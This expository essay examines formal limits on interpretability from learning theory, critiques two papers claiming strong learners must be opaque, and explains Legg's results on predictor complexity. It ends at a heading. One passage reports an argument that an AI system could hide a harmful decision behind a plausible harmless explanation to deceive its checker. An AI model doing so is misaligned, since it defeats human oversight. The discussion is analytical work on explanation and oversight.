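# Formal limits on the interpretability of learned models from learning theory

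## Learning, description length and the meanings of "interpretable"

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies mathematically how much data and computation a procedure needs to learn from examples, and which rules it cannot learn. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a model produces its outputs. A small group of theoretical papers connects the two subjects, and some claim that understanding must fail somewhere once a learning system is powerful enough. *Gödel Incompleteness Theorem for PAC Learnable Theory* (2024) states this in an abstract revised in February 2025: "There are always objects that make a strong enough machine learning algorithm uninterpretable". If this holds for real systems, engineering cannot make every decision of a capable model intelligible. Whether it holds depends on what "strong enough", "always" and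 "uninterpretable" mean, and testing it requires only a few older definitions.

### Learning from examples

A learner is an algorithm that takes examples and outputs a learned model, which is a function together with the code or weights that compute it. The examples are inputs with their correct labels, and the concept is the true rule that assigns those labels. The hypothesis class is the set of functions the learner can output. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the example of a bank. The inputs are customers' credit histories, the labels record who defaulted, and the model predicts who will default next.

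The standard definition of success is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The error parameter ε is the share of future inputs on which the model may be wrong. The confidence parameter δ is the probability with which the whole procedure may fail, for instance because the sample is unrepresentative. A learner PAC-learns a class of concepts if, for every concept in the class, every probability distribution over inputs and every choice of ε and δ, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a model whose error is at most ε. The examples are drawn independently from the same distribution on which the error is measured, and their number may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Kanade points out in *Computational Learning Theory* that requiring zero error would usually be too strict, because two concepts can differ on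 a single input that the sample will almost never contain.

For a finite hypothesis class H the theory gives a simple sufficient number of examples. Suppose H contains the concept, and the learner always outputs some member of H that agrees with every example it has seen. Then it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The proof is short. A function with error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε. It agrees with all m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| such functions, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with the whole sample is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

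A conjunction over 20 yes-or-no features is a rule such as "feature 1 is present, feature 3 is present and feature 8 is absent". It can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so the class has 3^20 members, about 3.5 billion. With error 0.05 and confidence 0.99 (δ = 0.01), the bound is (20 ln 3 + ln 100)/0.05, or about 532 examples, compared with 1,048,576 possible inputs. UW-Madison's *Learning Theory Part 1* has the same calculation for 10 features (312 examples) and for 100 (2,290). Ten times as many features require about seven times as much data, although the class grows from 59,049 rules to about 5 × 10^47.

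These numbers of examples are sufficient, but they can be larger than necessary. One learner for conjunctions starts with a rule that both requires and forbids every feature, then deletes each condition that a positive example contradicts. Kanade first analyses this learner directly and gets a bound of about 6,600 examples for the case above. A different proof, using the general theorem, lowers the bound to 532 for the same learner.

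The logarithm in the bound measures description length, since singling out one member of H takes about log₂|H| bits. For a conjunction over 20 features, that is 32 bits. If H contained every possible labelling of the inputs, a single member would take over a million bits, and the bound would rise to about 14.5 million examples, many more than there are inputs. Aaronson reads this as a partial mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. However, people may not be able to understand a hypothesis just because they can learn it from modest data. Its short description may be only a position in a list, such as "number 2,117,000,003 in the catalogue", which takes 32 bits but explains nothing about the hypothesis.

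Many classes have continuous parameters and therefore infinitely many members. For these, the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces ln|H|. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. One example is the class of functions that output 1 inside an interval on a line and 0 outside it. An interval can contain both of two points, neither, only the left one or only the right one. No interval can label three points 1, 0, 1, because any interval containing the outer two also contains the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. A general bound from 1989, which UW-Madison reproduces, then gives about 3,200 examples at the same error and confidence as before. If the VC dimension is infinite, no learner can PAC-learn the class.

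VC dimension is a property of a class of functions, not of a single model. A class with one member has VC dimension zero, however complicated that member is. *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025) shows that if labels are written as +1 and −1, multiplying every function in a class by the same fixed function, however complicated, leaves the VC dimension unchanged. Doing this to a class of intervals can make its functions unreadable, but the class remains exactly as learnable as before. A theorem about VC dimension therefore does not by itself settle whether anyone can understand a particular learned model.

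In proper learning, the learned model must belong to the class that contains the concept; improper learning lifts this restriction. Suppose the concept is an "or" of three conjunctions. A proper learner must output a model in that form. An improper learner may output an "and" of many clauses, each an "or" of three conditions, that makes identical predictions. Kanade requires only that a computer can evaluate the output in reasonable time. If each conjunction has 20 conditions, the rewritten form can have as many as 8,000 clauses, which makes it much harder for a person to read. However, requiring the compact form can make the search for a model computationally hard.

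### The length of the shortest program

Theorists measure the complexity of a single model, rather than a class of models, with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a given object. If the object is written as a string of bits x, and U is a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program, then K_U(x) is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes U print x and halt. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but a string of a million coin flips almost certainly does not, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, stresses that the measure applies to individual objects, without assuming a probability distribution. It also applies to a learned model, but the result depends on whether the object is the model's function or its weights. Many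 settings of the weights can compute the same function, so the shortest program for the function may be much shorter than the shortest program for the particular weights.

The definition depends on U only up to an additive constant. If V is another universal machine, there is a fixed program that makes U imitate V, and placing it in front of any program for V gives a program for U. Hence K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, where c is the length of the imitating program and is the same for every x. The same argument works with U and V swapped, though the constant may differ. For programming languages, c is roughly the length of a Python interpreter written in LISP, or the reverse.

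How much the constant matters depends on the size of the object. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes a remark by Kolmogorov that he expected "reasonable" machines to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. But a machine need not be reasonable, and *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that for any given string there is some machine on which its complexity is minimal. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes up 112 billion bits, so the constant is negligible. A page of explanation is perhaps 20,000 bits, and with an ill-chosen machine the constant c could be as large as the whole page. Results that hold "up to a constant" are therefore informative for large models but can be uninformative for short explanations.

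Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. To confirm that a program is the shortest, one would have to run every shorter candidate, but some of these never halt, and there is no general way to tell which. As *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains, one can approach the true value from above by finding ever shorter programs that work. However, there is no general way to know when one has found the shortest.

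### Five formal meanings of "interpretable"

None of these definitions mentions a person. To prove anything about interpretability, a theorist has to substitute a mathematical condition for human understanding, and at least five such conditions are in use. Under each of them, an explanation is faithful if one can recover the model's behaviour from it, either fully or up to a stated error. A model is opaque on an input if no explanation of the kind under discussion is right for that input. Opacity is therefore relative to a kind of explanation, and a model that is opaque under one condition may not be opaque under another.

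*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) describes a user with a vocabulary of concepts, a meaning for each concept and limited capacity to compute. The user understands a model if it uses the concepts with the same meanings, if those concepts determine its output, and if it combines them in ways the user can follow. This user is still idealised, but the description is enough to show what each formal condition leaves out about the person trying to understand the model.

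The most permissive condition is membership in an approved class. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) assume that someone has already judged each candidate model interpretable or not, without defining interpretability themselves, and they study learning restricted to the approved models. The approved class might be decision trees below a certain size, linear rules, or image classifiers for which a panel of annotators finds the highlighted regions sensible. The judgment applies to a model's representation, so the same function can be approved in one form and rejected in another. The results hold whatever criteria the judges use, but the framework doesn't analyze how people understand a model. Dziugaite and colleagues note that it also doesn't allow for judges who disagree or for judging predictions one at a time.

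Under a second condition, a model counts as interpretable if some program or formula below a given length computes it. This condition is more objective but less closely tied to what a reader can understand. A compressed file is short but illegible, and a short program may take too long to run. Length also depends on the language. The rule "an odd number of the 20 features are present" is one easy sentence, but writing it as an "or" of conjunctions takes at least 524,288 conjunctions, a result that Kanade sets as an exercise. Aaronson argues that changing only the vocabulary usually makes descriptions only modestly longer, whereas using a less expressive language can make them exponentially longer. Which language is closest to the one people think in cannot be determined mathematically.

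Other results require a shallow decision tree over a vocabulary, the set of simple features or rules that an explanation may use. Each step in the tree tests one item from the vocabulary, and the tree's depth is the largest number of tests on any path to an answer. With a depth of five, a person can check any single verdict in at most five steps. At a depth of 20, each path is still manageable, but the tree may have more than a million endings, and nobody can grasp the whole tree. A term's meaning in the model may also differ from the reader's, a problem that Barbiero and colleagues list first. If the tree tests whether an object is "round" and the model's test for roundness differs from the reader's, the tree is easy to read but misleading.

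A local explanation accounts for a model's output on one input. The formal condition here is that it rules out members of the hypothesis class that the user had considered possible. Suppose the user knows only that the model is a conjunction over 20 features, and sees it output "no" on some input. That output eliminates the conjunctions which the input satisfies, about 0.03 per cent of the 3.5 billion candidates. Now add the explanation "because the model requires feature 7, and it is absent". Only a third of all conjunctions require feature 7, so the explanation eliminates two thirds of the candidates. The share eliminated measures how much an explanation reveals about the model. This measure assumes a user who knows the hypothesis class and can work out the eliminations, and it does not reflect whether the explanation tells a refused loan applicant what to change, which is what the applicant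 most wants to know.

Under the last condition, a model is interpretable if an algorithm can efficiently answer questions about it, such as which features were enough to produce an output or what is the smallest change that would reverse it. In complexity theory, "efficiently" means in polynomial time. A model can meet this condition without anyone understanding it, since a user may get an answer about one case and learn nothing about the next. Polynomial time is also only a rough guide to speed in practice. Aaronson concedes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10000, although in theory the first counts as inefficient and the second as efficient.

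### What decides how much a theorem proves

The strength of a proof that some model is opaque, in any of these senses, depends a lot on whether it concerns some learner or every learner. It is trivial that some learner outputs opaque models, because one can write a learner that scrambles its own code. In statements about every learner, the order of the quantifiers matters. In the "no free lunch" theorem as Sutherland presents it, the hypothesis class has VC dimension at least 2m. For every learner that sees m examples, there is then a distribution on which the learner's error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some model in the class is perfect on that distribution. The bad distribution depends on the learner and on m, so the theorem does not show that every learner fails on the same distribution.

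Limits on interpretability also differ in whether they apply to some input or to most inputs. PAC learning tolerates mistakes on a small share of inputs, and we can hold explanations to the same standard. If all 1,048,576 inputs in the earlier example are equally likely, an explanation with error 0.05 may be wrong on as many as 52,428 of them. If a theorem shows only that one input is opaque, that input is less than a millionth of the total. It could matter a great deal, such as in a safety-critical system, but its existence does not make the model opaque in general.

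Learning theory mostly studies the worst case, and trained models need not be worst cases. Sutherland discusses a recent argument that overlooks this. Van Rooij and colleagues (2024) proved a hardness theorem about learning and concluded that AI systems built in the next few decades could not come close to a human mind. In Sutherland's reading, the theorem shows that any given polynomial-time learner will fail on some distributions, if a common conjecture in complexity theory is true. It does not show that human behaviour is one of those distributions. Some distributions are very easy to learn, such as one in which the right response to everything is "banana please". Results about interpretability can have the same limitation. A proof that some neural network of a certain size has no short explanation leaves open whether training on real data ever produces that network or one like it.

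Finally, a theorem may show that no explanation exists, or only that none can be found with reasonable effort. For example, every string has a shortest program, whose length is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, but no algorithm finds that program for every string. Similarly, the bound for finite classes guarantees that a model which fits the data will predict well but, as Aaronson notes, gives no method for finding one. A rejected loan applicant goes without an explanation in either case, but the possible remedies differ. If an explanation exists, a better algorithm might find it for the models that matter, or the learner might record it during training while the information is still available. If none exists, the only remedies are to accept another kind of explanation or to train a different model.

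## Two papers that claim strong learners must be uninterpretable

*Gödel Incompleteness Theorem for PAC Learnable Theory*, by Ma, Wu and Han, contains the most direct claim that a strong learner must be opaque somewhere. They posted it on 16 July 2024 and revised it on 15 February 2025. In the February abstract, they state that some objects make a strong enough algorithm uninterpretable, and add that this limits how well strong AI can generalize. In the third and current version, they changed the title to *Complexity as Axiomatic Incompleteness* and dropped the statement about uninterpretability from the abstract. That statement remains in the introduction to the supplement, as does the theorem behind it, that some outputs are learnable but have no interpreter. A paper from March 2026 reaches a similar conclusion by comparing language models with the rule-based programs of earlier decades,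 but neither paper's argument establishes its conclusion.

### The proof

The word "interpreter" comes from computing, where a Python interpreter turns program text into behaviour. Ma, Wu and Han start from the idea that information must pass through some interpreter before anyone can observe it. Complexity then depends on the interpreter, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal machine. They treat the search for the best interpreter as PAC learning, where H is the set of candidate interpreters and S is the system of outputs, and they assert a one-to-one correspondence between H and S. In standard terms, an interpreter is a hypothesis and H is the hypothesis class.

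They first derive a bound on the number of examples by the standard argument for finite classes.

The new part concerns objects with several components, which they combine with the tensor product. Take two features, A and B. Write "A" as the vector (1, 0) and "not A" as (0, 1), and do the same for B. The tensor product of (p, q) and (r, s) is a 2-by-2 table of all the pairwise products, with first row (pr, ps) and second row (qr, qs). So B⊗A is a table with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, while (not B)⊗(not A) has its only 1 in the bottom right. The proof turns on their sum,

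B⊗A + (not B)⊗(not A),

which has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is the 2-by-2 identity matrix. Read as a rule about two features, it answers "yes" when A and B are both present or both absent.

This sum cannot be written as a single product. Call the entries of a table a and b in the first row and c and d in the second. If the table is a single product, then a = pr, b = ps, c = qr and d = qs for some numbers p, q, r and s, so ad and bc both equal pqrs and ad − bc = 0. But for the identity matrix, ad − bc = 1. Ma, Wu and Han conclude that a learner can reach this output although no interpreter corresponds to it.

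Almost every table is not a single product, because a table has more free numbers than a product does. With n two-valued components, the table has 2^n entries. A single product has only n + 1 free numbers, because each component supplies two, but n − 1 of the resulting 2n only rescale the others. The difference is 2^n − n − 1, which is 1 for n = 2, matching the single equation ad − bc = 0, and 1,013 for n = 10.

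All of this is correct, elementary linear algebra. Conrad remarks in teaching notes on tensor products that a tensor product usually contains elements that are not single products. PlanetMath's entry *simple tensor* defines the rank of a tensor as the smallest number of single products that add up to it. The 2×2 identity matrix has rank 2. The difficult step is from "rank 2" to "has no interpreter".

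### Sums on one side only

Ma, Wu and Han allow sums of products among the outputs, but they test only single products when they look for an interpreter. Their supplement, however, defines the combined space of interpreters as a span, meaning the set of all sums and multiples of products. This span contains the identity matrix, which is the sum of the two products above, so the output they say has no interpreter does have one under their definition.

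A figure in the supplement suggests a different definition, in which the outputs and the interpreters are all products. Under that definition there is no gap, because the sum is missing from both. The gap appears only if the definition allows sums as outputs but not as interpreters, and the paper gives no reason for treating the two differently.

The one-to-one correspondence between H and S raises the same problem, because it gives every output an interpreter. The correspondence may be meant to hold only for single components, but it extends to the combined spaces if it respects addition and scaling. The extension matches each product of outputs with the product of the corresponding interpreters, and each sum with the corresponding sum. It therefore matches the identity matrix with a sum of two products of interpreters.

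A table whose entries are all 0 or 1 is an ordinary yes-or-no rule, with 1 for "yes". Apart from the rule that always answers "no", these tables are single products exactly when the rule is a conjunction. The vector for each feature is then (1, 0) if the rule requires the feature, (0, 1) if it forbids it and (1, 1) if it ignores it. Two features allow 16 rules, of which ten pass the test ad − bc = 0. The six that fail are "A and B agree", "A and B differ" and four versions of "or", including "A or B" itself. For yes-or-no rules, then, the theorem reduces to the fact that some rules are not conjunctions, and a person who understands "A and B" will have no trouble with "A or B".

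Even the list of exceptions depends on notation, although changing the notation doesn't change anyone's understanding of a rule. Suppose we write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, as is common in learning theory. The rule "A and B agree" now has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its determinant is 1 − 1 = 0, and it is the product of (1, −1) with itself. The rule "A and B" has rows (1, −1) and (−1, −1), with determinant −2, so it now fails the test it passed before.

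The number of products is a poor measure of readability for larger rules too. The rule "an odd number of the 20 features are present" is enormously long when written as an "or" of conjunctions, but it is a single product of 20 factors in the ±1 notation. The dimension count measures how rare single products are in a large space, so it is weak evidence of how many rules a person could follow.

### What "learnable" and "strong enough" mean in the theorem

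The bound on the number of examples contains ln|H|, so it requires H to be finite. But later in the proof, H is a vector space. Over the real numbers, even a one-dimensional vector space is infinite, so the bound gives no information.

One can repair this by returning to yes-or-no rules, where H is finite even if it contains every possible labelling of the inputs. Restricting H to conjunctions greatly reduces the data needed, but the learner then cannot learn rules that are not conjunctions. For example, if the true rule is "A and B agree", every conjunction gets at least one of the four combinations of A and B wrong, so its error is at least 0.25 when the combinations are equally likely. Ma, Wu and Han's theorem also needs superpositions, which are sums of this kind, to be learnable, but elsewhere in the supplement they call superpositions unlearnable.

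PAC learnability is a property of a class of concepts. The supplement defines it that way, but the theorem applies it to individual objects, where it means almost nothing. A learner that ignores the data and always outputs a given rule learns that rule with zero error, so every object is "learnable" in this sense, including objects no practical learner would ever find.

The proof has no condition that corresponds to a learner being "strong enough". The construction works with two features, and no learner appears after the bound on examples. If strength means a richer hypothesis class, the relationship is the opposite of the one claimed, because a learner that can output sums has no exceptions left. The proof also does not support the February abstract's remark about generalization. The proof's only statement about error on new inputs is the bound on examples, which guarantees that the error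 will be small.

The comparison with Gödel fails at the same point. Gödel proved in 1931 that if an algorithm can list the axioms of a consistent system, and they are rich enough for basic arithmetic, then there is a statement the system can neither prove nor refute. One can add that statement as an axiom, but the enlarged system has another undecided statement. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, traces most of the results in this family to a combination of Cantor's diagonal argument and the liar's paradox, in which a sentence denies its own truth. Ma, Wu and Han use no self-reference of this kind, and enlarging H once, from products to sums, closes their gap permanently.

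Some incompleteness results about learning are valid. Shane Legg proved one about powerful predictors, and Brcic and Yampolskiy cite proofs that for certain problems it is undecidable whether learning is possible. Those proofs concern whether a successful learner exists, so they don't establish whether a person could understand the model it outputs.

H can be read more charitably as an approved class in the sense of Dziugaite and colleagues, where the single products are the models that some judge finds interpretable. The theorem would then mean that a learner free to output other models may output one that the judge has not approved. This is true of any approved class that leaves something out. It would matter only if there were reason to think that people understand only single products, but people also understand "A or B", which is not a single product. Without such a judge, the proof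 does not involve human understanding. A learned model is itself a hypothesis, and therefore an interpreter in this paper's sense, so an interpreter exists whenever a learner succeeds.

### The argument from expert systems

The March 2026 paper cites Ma, Wu and Han but does not depend on their proof. Its subject is large language models, and its thesis is that their valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that human-readable rules cannot fully capture. The comparison is with expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules which engineers wrote down, typically after questioning specialists. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

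1. Suppose that a complete set of human-readable rules described everything a language model can do.
2. That set of rules would be functionally equivalent to an expert system.
3. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models, as some forty years of experience have shown.
4. The set of rules would therefore be both as capable as the model and weaker than it, so it cannot exist.

The paper also supports its thesis by likening what happens in training to the Chinese philosophical concept of *wu*, sudden insight that comes through practice. It further argues that human language and logic are poorly matched to trained models, because they work with discrete units, while a trained model depends on a great many continuous quantities that affect one another.

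The problem is that step 3 has two meanings. One is that the expert systems people have built are weaker than today's language models, which experience shows. But the contradiction requires the other meaning, that every possible set of readable rules is weaker, including those nobody has written. The imagined rules count as an expert system under step 2, and by assumption they can do everything the model can, so they would be the first expert system that is not weaker. Ruling this out in advance assumes the conclusion.

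The same reasoning would have led to a false conclusion in 2010, when every existing program was much worse than a person at open-ended conversation. One could have argued that a complete computational account of conversation would be a program, that programs are strictly weaker than people, and that the valuable part of conversation is therefore whatever no program can capture. Language models refute this. The record up to 2010 was accurate, but it covered only the programs people had written by then.

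People can also fail to write down a rule that exists. Suppose a specialist sorts cases correctly by a conjunction over 20 features but cannot say how. Engineers who question the specialist may never find the right conjunction among billions of candidates, while a learner can find a nearly perfect one from a few hundred labelled cases. The learned model then succeeds where the hand-written system fails, yet it fits on one line and is perfectly readable. The hand-written system fails because the specialist cannot put into words what Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge.

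The history of expert systems is still decent evidence against short explanations of a whole language model in familiar terms. Many capable people spent decades looking for compact rules, in everyday vocabulary, that would handle language and common sense. If a short and adequate set had existed, they would probably have found at least large parts of it. This history is much weaker evidence against long explanations, or against explanations whose vocabulary comes from studying the model itself, because nobody was able to look for those.

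Taken literally, the conclusion is false, because any language model's code and weights are already a complete set of discrete rules for it. A digital computer stores each weight with finitely many digits, and a person could carry out every step of the computation on paper. The obstacle is therefore the size of the description, not a mismatch between discrete thought and continuous systems. Reading the weights of a seven-billion-weight model at one per second would take about 220 years, and the reader would understand little from it. The conclusion therefore depends on what "human-readable" means, and the useful question is how short an explanation can be before it becomes inaccurate. Rao's complexity gap theorem, which the paper also cites, approaches that question with a proof, whereas the expert-system argument relies only on the historical record.

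Step 2 also has a weakness, because a readable account need not be a list of if-then rules. An equation for a planet's orbit is short and understandable, but no finite list of cases would exactly reproduce the continuous motion it describes. A description of an algorithm, with loops and intermediate results, isn't an expert system in the historical sense either. We can therefore learn little about explanations in these forms from the record of expert systems.

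Even a sound contradiction would not justify the word "exactly". It would show that no set of rules captures everything the model does, so any set misses at least one capability. Suppose a model has a hundred capabilities that expert systems lacked, and 99 of them follow short rules that nobody wrote down. The remaining one would be enough to produce the contradiction, but most of what made the model valuable would be explainable.

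### Complete and adequate explanations

The expert-system argument assumes that explaining a system means being able to replace it. A good explanation of a chess program's move may be just that the program searched eight moves ahead and found that the alternative loses the queen. This local explanation can be right about the move, but nobody could play at the program's level with only that sentence. Similarly, an explanation of the whole program could be right on 95 per cent of positions, and a player who relied on it could still be weaker than the program.

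Brcic and Yampolskiy found a similar problem in an earlier claim, known as unexplainability, that some decisions of an intelligent system can have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. They list the claim as unproven. The argument for it treats an explanation as a proof, in order to apply the known limits on proofs, and leaves open what the explanation's accuracy should be measured against. They hold that only the entire computation explains a decision perfectly. If so, no simplified explanation can be perfect, whether it is of a payroll program or a language model, and the standard is therefore too strict to separate opaque systems from intelligible ones.

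Brcic and Yampolskiy also describe a problem with explanations that leave out part of the computation. Several such explanations usually fit the same decision, and someone who sees only the decision and the explanation cannot tell whether it is the correct one. A system could hide a harmful decision by giving a harmless explanation that fits equally well, and a better model of the person checking would make this easier. They give only a proof sketch, and the result holds only if the checker has no further information. A checker who can run the system on new inputs or inspect its weights can eliminate some of the false explanations. How many depends on the system and the effort available, and an impossibility theorem this general does not determine the number.

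The March 2026 paper's conclusion is milder than its thesis. It grants that interpretability research narrows blind spots and claims only that complete explanation *may* be unreachable in principle. It recommends relying less on training a model to behave well and more on restricting what the model can access, arguing that nobody can see what the valuable part of the model is doing. That advice doesn't need an impossibility result, because restricting access makes sense whenever people have not yet verified how a system will behave, even if a full explanation exists and someone may find it later.

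## Why a predictor that learns every simple sequence must itself be complex

The gap in Ma, Wu and Han disappears if interpreters, like outputs, can be sums. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a more robust limit, which enlarging the learner does not remove. A computable predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given Kolmogorov complexity must have roughly that complexity itself. Legg also proved that, above a modest complexity threshold, no formal proof can establish that a particular predictor has this ability. Both results hold, the second after a small repair, but they concern the learner's program, while opacity is a property of the learned model.

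Legg asked whether a computable method of prediction could be as simple and as general as Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and which, like Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable. Solomonoff induction treats every program as a possible explanation of the data, gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, drops the programs that the data contradict and averages the predictions of the rest. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) presents a guarantee for methods of this kind. If the true explanation starts with weight w, the expected errors add up to at most ln(1/w) over an infinite sequence of predictions, where the error at each step is a squared distance between the predicted and the true probabilities. An explanation 1,000 bits long has weight 2^(−1000), so the total is at most about 693.

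### Learning in the limit

In Legg's setting, the data are an infinite sequence of bits generated by some program. A predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits, always halts, and outputs one bit as its prediction of the next, with no limit on time or memory. It combines the learner and the learned model, which PAC learning treats separately. The program is the learner, and the rule by which it continues after a particular history is the learned model.

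A predictor p learns to predict a sequence x_1 x_2 x_3 … if it makes no errors after some point, meaning that there is a number m such that p(x_1 … x_n) = x_(n+1) for every n ≥ m. Nobody needs to know m, and it may be enormous, so a predictor that outputs 0 for the first trillion symbols and only then starts to learn can still satisfy the definition. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) uses nearly the same criterion for labelled examples, and distinguishes it from a stricter one that sets a single limit on the number of mistakes for all sequences.

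K again stands for Kolmogorov complexity. For an infinite sequence ω, K(ω) is the length of the shortest program that prints ω forever. For a predictor p, K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p, so padding a predictor with useless code doesn't raise its complexity.

Complex sequences can be easy to predict. A million coin flips followed by zeros forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always outputs 0 learns it. A short program that looks for repetition will also learn any sequence that repeats one random block, however long the block. Every computable sequence can be learned by a predictor about as complex as the sequence, which generates the sequence and outputs the next symbol. This leaves open whether one short predictor could learn every computable sequence.

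### A sequence that the predictor always gets wrong

Legg's Lemma 3.3 shows that for every predictor p there is a computable sequence, of complexity at most K(p) plus a constant, on which every prediction of p is wrong. The proof constructs the sequence by a diagonal argument like Cantor's. The first term is the opposite of p's output on the empty string, and each later term is the opposite of p's output on the terms before it.

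Take a predictor that outputs the majority symbol so far, and 0 when there is a tie:

| Symbols so far | Majority | Prediction | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | tie | 0 | 1 |

The result is 101010…, one of the simplest patterns, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong. However, Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, shows that no computable predictor has a lower long-run error rate than this one on the flips of a biased coin. If the coin gives 1 in 70 per cent of flips, the majority rule errs on 30 per cent of them.

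We can add a rule that the predictor continues the alternation if the string has at least two symbols and has alternated so far. It then learns 101010…, but the same construction now produces 1001 followed by 101010…, and the new predictor gets every symbol of that sequence wrong. If we added another rule, the construction would produce another sequence that the predictor gets wrong.

The program that generates the bad sequence consists of p and a few lines that run p and flip its output, so the complexity of the sequence exceeds K(p) by at most a constant.

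Predicting with probabilities helps little, because the construction then picks whichever symbol the predictor assigns the lower probability. In Leshem's version, the generating program estimates the predictor's probability to within 1/6, which is accurate enough that the predictor is expected to get at least a third of all symbols wrong. Another computable predictor makes no errors on the same sequence. Leshem connects this to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument against universal methods of induction.

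### The lower bound and a predictor that nearly meets it

Let C_n be the set of sequences with complexity at most n, and P_n the set of predictors that learn every sequence in C_n. Legg's Theorem 4.3 states that every p in P_n satisfies

K(p) > n − c,

where c is the same constant for all n and p. To prove it, take any p in P_n and the sequence ω on which p is always wrong. Since p learns everything in C_n and does not learn ω, the sequence lies outside C_n, so K(ω) > n. But K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, where c is the length of the code that runs p and flips its output. Together these give the bound. If c is 200 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity 10,000 needs more than 9,800 bits, however much data and time it has.

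The bound is almost exact. In Lemma 4.2, Legg constructs a predictor in P_n with complexity at most n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) plus a constant, which for n = 1,000 is about 1,021 bits plus the constant. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of length n or less that keep printing forever. After k symbols of data, it runs all programs of length n or less in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols each. It then finds the first of these h programs, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data, and predicts that program's next symbol.

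Suppose there were only three programs. Program A prints 010101… forever, program B prints 0110 and then runs forever without printing more, and program C prints 000… forever, so h = 2. The data are A's sequence. Early on, B may be one of the first two programs to reach the required length, and the predictor may err. From the fifth symbol on, only A and C can reach that length, and C contradicts the data, so the predictor follows A and is always right. Without h, the predictor could not determine whether to keep waiting for B. If it waited for all three programs, it would never predict the fifth symbol, and if it stopped after a fixed time, it might cut off a slow program that was right.

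There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of length n or less, so writing down h takes about n bits. These bits account for nearly all of the predictor's complexity.

Even a single sequence can require a complex predictor. Legg's Theorem 6.1 states that for every n there is a sequence of complexity about n, up to a logarithmic term, that no predictor shorter than n bits learns. The proof combines all predictors shorter than n bits into one, which always copies whichever has made the fewest errors so far. It then applies the diagonal construction to the combined predictor, so the predictor being copied is wrong at every step. Since there are only finitely many predictors, the lowest error count must keep rising, so each of them makes infinitely many errors.

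### Power that no formal system can prove

Legg's construction guarantees that powerful predictors exist. Anyone relying on one would want a proof of its power, but Theorem 7.1 rules out such proofs above a threshold. Let F be a consistent formal system that can express statements of the form "p is in P_n". Then there is a number m such that, for every n above m, F cannot prove "p is in P_n" for any predictor p that is in P_n.

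The argument follows Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Chaitin showed that a formal system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds a certain bound. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs for the first such string and print it. That program would then be a shorter description of the string than the proof allows.

Similarly, a program can list all proofs in F, search for one ending in "p is in P_n", and print the first such p. It needs a description of F, the code for the search, and the number n. The first two have a fixed total length a, and n takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. If the search succeeds, then K(p) is at most about a + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n. But if p is in P_n, then K(p) > n − c. For large n these bounds conflict, so the search never succeeds. If a and c add up to 1,000 bits, for example, the conflict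 begins at n = 1,017. Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine.

The proof needs a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. A consistent system can still prove false statements, so the search might print a p that is not in P_n, and no conflict would follow. The theorem holds if F proves only true statements, or if F is strong enough to prove Theorem 4.3, as the usual axioms of mathematics are.

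A threshold of 1,000 bits is the length of 125 characters of text, and almost all useful software is longer. But the theorem concerns only the claim that a predictor eventually learns every sequence up to complexity n, so longer programs can still be analysed in other ways. For n = 2,000, one could in principle write out Legg's predictor once for each possible value of h and prove that at least one program on the list is in P_2000, but nobody could prove which one.

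Legg extends both results to reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts to maximise future rewards and so must predict them. Legg goes further in the abstract, claiming that Gödel incompleteness limits the mathematical study of "intelligent systems in general". This is too broad, since mathematicians can still prove many other things about such systems.

Nintil's 2016 blog post *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* uses Legg's results as an analogy to argue that nobody will be able to prove an advanced AI system safe. A commenter replied that a safety proof can assume the system is powerful and show that it is then safe. This logic is correct. For example, if we add a rule to any predictor that makes it output 0 whenever the last ten symbols were all 1, we can easily prove that it never predicts an eleventh 1 in a row. The proof doesn't depend on what the original predictor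 can learn. Useful safety properties are much harder to prove, but not because of Theorem 7.1. The blogger later added a note expressing more optimism about the project.

### Which sequences require a complex predictor

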